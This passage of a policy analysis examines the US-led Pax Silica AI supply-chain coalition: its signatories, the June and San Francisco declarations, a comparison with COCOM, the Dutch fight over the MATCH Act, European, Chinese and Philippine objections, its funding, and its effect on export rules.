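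The largest group joined in June, around a second summit in Washington. It included Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission, which signed for the EU. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) also names Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama. Reports from that week put the total at 22 or 24. But Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel* records ten new signatories in June, and Norway had been the fifteenth to sign, which makes 25. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) gives the same figure for August.

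That total counts the EU as one signatory and leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but takes part without signing. It may also be slightly out of date, because Lithuania's foreign ministry proposed on 28 August that the country join, according to the Lithuanian Government Chancellery's *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026).

### Three texts with different signatories

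Pax Silica has produced two more texts since the founding declaration, and a country can sign one without the others.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | 12 December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperation on AI supply chains |
| Joint statement on AI opportunity | 25 June 2026 | 35 | Light regulation and wider access to AI |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 | Protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure |

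In the June statement, governments commit to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). They also agree to expand access to computing power, make cross-border venture investment easier and explore exporting AI technology together. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) notes that Bahrain signed without being a member of Pax Silica. Estonia signed as an observer, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). As an EU member, Estonia must apply the EU's AI Act regardless of any commitments it makes to the United States.

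The San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity is closer to export control. Its stated purpose includes stopping the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. The ten signatories are the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists the five working groups they proposed:

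- innovation policy
- adoption of advanced AI
- supply-chain cooperation
- secure industrial hubs
- technology security and resilience

The last group is the obvious place to coordinate export controls. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration so far imposes no trade restrictions. Helberg promised working groups in January, and it took ten months just to propose them.

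### Compared with COCOM

Unlike COCOM's members, Pax Silica's members do not jointly decide what to control. The lack of a treaty does not explain why Pax Silica is weaker, since COCOM had none either.

| | COCOM | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Binding force | No treaty, but governments put joint decisions into their own rules | Political declarations, with no joint licensing decisions to carry out |
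| Common lists | Weapons, atomic energy and industrial goods | None |
| Veto | One member could block an exception | None over another member's sales |
| Enforcement | National law, sometimes with American pressure | National law, with a promise to cooperate |
| Benefits to members | Some assurance that other members would refuse the same sales, and American aid in the early years | Help with buying American AI, and possible investment |

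The help with buying is what the Atlantic Council describes as "concierge" services for countries that want American AI products. These services are useful, but Nvidia's customers outside Pax Silica can also get help from the company's sales staff.

COCOM's members were mostly suppliers, while Pax Silica combines suppliers with customers and mineral producers. This mix suits building factories and mines, but it would make it difficult to agree on a common list of controls. The UAE, for example, would help decide on rules meant partly to stop chips from being diverted through the UAE. The ten San Francisco signatories might agree more easily, but they do not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, and controls on chipmaking would soon fail without them.

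American bilateral agreements can be much more demanding than the founding declaration of Pax Silica. In its October 2025 trade agreement with the United States, Malaysia promised to align with controls that Washington imposes alone and to keep its companies from supplying what those controls block. The declaration contains no equivalent promises. Washington negotiated with Malaysia while threatening it with tariffs, whereas for the declaration it needed Japan, Britain and four other countries to accept the same wording on the same day.

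Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, approvingly calls the arrangement a "hub-and-spoke model", which has both a shared declaration and separate agreements with each partner. Helberg stressed the value of Washington's bilateral relationship with the UAE at the June summit, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

Still, a summit lets the partners meet each other. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* reports that the Emirati delegation held talks with Finland, India, Israel, South Korea, Norway and several other members. If such talks led to joint projects or shared rules, the partners would begin to have ties that do not depend on Washington. But the talks have not stopped countries from competing for chips, because each member still negotiates its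 own supply. Qatar, for example, concluded its chip deal ten months after joining.

### The Netherlands joins and keeps arguing

The Netherlands is the best test of whether membership brings a supplier's policy closer to Washington's or gives the supplier influence over American rules. It attended the first summit but did not sign, and stayed out for months despite repeated American approaches. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in Washington on 23 June 2026.

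He had made the trip mainly to argue against the MATCH Act, the bill that could extend American controls to allied companies' chipmaking equipment. The bill would also restrict servicing. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, cites the newspaper Financieele Dagblad as reporting that the targeted machines account for about a fifth of the revenue ASML expected in 2026. ASML's most advanced machines were not at issue because China has been unable to buy them since 2019.

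The Dutch government said it had waited to join alongside its European partners, and the Commission signed on the same day. The government had also worried in 2023 about facing Chinese retaliation alone when it restricted some of ASML's sales. By joining, the cabinet hoped to show Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner whose existing restrictions were sufficient. Signing required little of the Netherlands, and the cabinet hoped it would help avoid a more burdensome law.

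The attempt had not worked by the end of November, when Sjoerdsma was still fighting the bill. Germany and Sweden, both members of Pax Silica, supported him against the United States. Membership did not persuade the Dutch to adopt the American position either. A few weeks before signing, the Dutch government had blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, the company that runs the country's digital login system, because it feared that US law could reach Dutch data.

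The test is not entirely fair, because the State Department runs Pax Silica and Congress writes the bill, so Helberg could not have promised the Dutch that Congress would drop it. But COCOM would at least have given the Dutch a committee in which to argue about servicing, and it would have needed their consent to expand the common list. Pax Silica gives them neither a committee nor a veto, and the Netherlands was not among the ten governments that proposed a working group on technology security.

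### European objections

*Pax Silica, perché l'Europa entrerà nel progetto americano sull'AI* (Rossi, 2026) reports that the EU joined the initiative after months of American pressure, when the ambassadors of its 27 members authorised the Commission to sign. France, among the strongest critics, called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe" and argued that it conflicted with the EU's plans to depend less on foreign technology. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, cites a Euronews report for both the French criticism and the Commission's confirmation that the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding.

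The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to European "tech sovereignty" and links it to a new law meant to strengthen Europe's chip industry. France and the Commission could read the declaration in opposite ways because it requires so little. The Commission is right that the EU gave up no legal power by signing. France worries more about what follows, since American officials have said openly that they want the whole world to use American AI technology.

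European governments were more cautious about the next text. Three days before the San Francisco signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that they objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and possible limits on their freedom to regulate. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. No EU country was among the ten signatories, although Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland had signed the founding declaration. This suggests that some members would resist if Pax Silica asked more of them.

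### China and the Philippines

Chinese state media describe Pax Silica as a bloc against China. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls it an "exclusive small circle" that is "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, but its language about economic coercion and unauthorised transfers leaves little doubt that China is the main concern. "Blockading" is an exaggeration, since the declaration does not stop any shipments. The restrictions on China come from American, Dutch and Japanese export rules, most of which predate Pax Silica.

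Ding Chun, a specialist on Europe at Fudan University, warned in Tao's article that members might face American controls beyond US borders and pressure to buy American products. The foreign direct product rule already imposes such controls on Dutch companies, and would even if the Netherlands had never joined. Pressure to buy American products is a more plausible effect of joining, particularly for governments that use the concierge service.

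In the Philippines, the opposition concerns land as well as foreign policy. As part of Pax Silica, the Philippine and US governments plan an industrial hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos have protested against it, and in August demonstrators gathered outside the American embassy in Manila. Signing the declaration required almost nothing of the Philippines, but a large project is much more visible and may harm the people who live near it in ways the negotiators did not consider.

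Projects of this kind are also what the coalition needs most if it is to achieve anything. But a government that signs the declaration may decide to do nothing more if it faces protests over the first building site.

### What supporters answer

Bean acknowledges that critics have called Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that its membership is inconsistent because Canada and Mexico are missing. He still considers it the best-placed group of its kind, because no country can supply all the minerals, machines, energy and skills that AI requires. A flexible arrangement lets the United States ask each partner for what that partner does best.

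The Atlantic Council sees an advantage in offering partners an economic future because, in earlier policies, the United States mostly asked them not to do business with Beijing. It also thinks the United States could use one initiative for minerals, chips, energy and data centres to avoid telling a country that it is a preferred partner in one field and a second-class one in another.

These are good arguments for forming a group, but they are less useful for judging whether this one works. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found the first summit "clear on purpose yet vague on implementation" in *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica*. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* goes further and argues that the declaration is mainly a signal to other countries, because it brings no new policy on chips.

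The United States also sent mixed signals from the start. President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China four days before the founders signed. Bean argued in *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* that this did not fit the stakes described at the summit, and that partners understandably had little confidence that the United States would remain committed. Factories and mines can take five to ten years to pay off, longer than the president who founded Pax Silica has left in office.

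### Money

On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. The full amount is less than the price of two of ASML's most advanced machines, and Bureaucracy Times could not determine from public records how much of it Congress had provided or the department had spent.

The plan therefore depends on other investors. The Atlantic Council reports that at least three members have made commitments through their sovereign wealth funds. Bean named Singapore's Temasek, the UAE's Mubadala and the Japanese company SoftBank as proposed investors, but he wanted to see early successes. A training initiative with Stanford University was one of the few results he could point to.

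The most developed proposal is a cargo-checking system in Panama called the Silicon Highway. It would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, use AI to pick out risky shipments and let trusted ones through faster. It might catch smugglers who ship servers under false descriptions. But the known smuggling of AI chips has run largely through Southeast Asia, so the system would probably do little about it until it expanded there. The department is considering Indonesia, among other countries, for a second phase. Because the system tracks cargo, it could not detect a Chinese company renting chips over a network.

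The State Department opened applications on 12 August and closed them eight days later. It offered up to three awards of no more than $50 million each, although the public listing showed total funding of $0. By 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had found no recipient or sign that work had begun, but it noted that an award could be missing from the records it searched.

Bean wanted investment announcements, contracts to buy minerals or construction on specific sites by Pax Silica's first anniversary on 12 December 2026. A Senate committee has asked the State Department for a strategy that covers the group, which is a more basic request.

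### Export rules

Changes in export rules would be stronger evidence of a coalition, but the record on them is mixed at best. Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, BIS announced the new licence requirement for AI chips sent there. Any trust Singapore had earned at the State Department did not carry over to the Commerce Department, which was concerned about diversion.

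Qatar did better, signing the same declaration and obtaining a promise of up to 300,000 chips eight days later. But talks on a deal that size probably began well before San Francisco, and Qatar, a Pax Silica member since January, was still in country group D. The UAE left group D in July, six months after joining, but BIS cited the country's defence ties and help against Iran as the reasons. None of the three cases shows that joining Pax Silica earns a country better access.

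The licence exception of September 2024, which rewarded countries for matching American controls, achieved more with less formality. Washington could offer Pax Silica members a similar exception for AI chips, with published conditions on customer checks and data centre security. Singapore would then know how to avoid the new licence requirement, and countries outside the group would have a practical reason to join.
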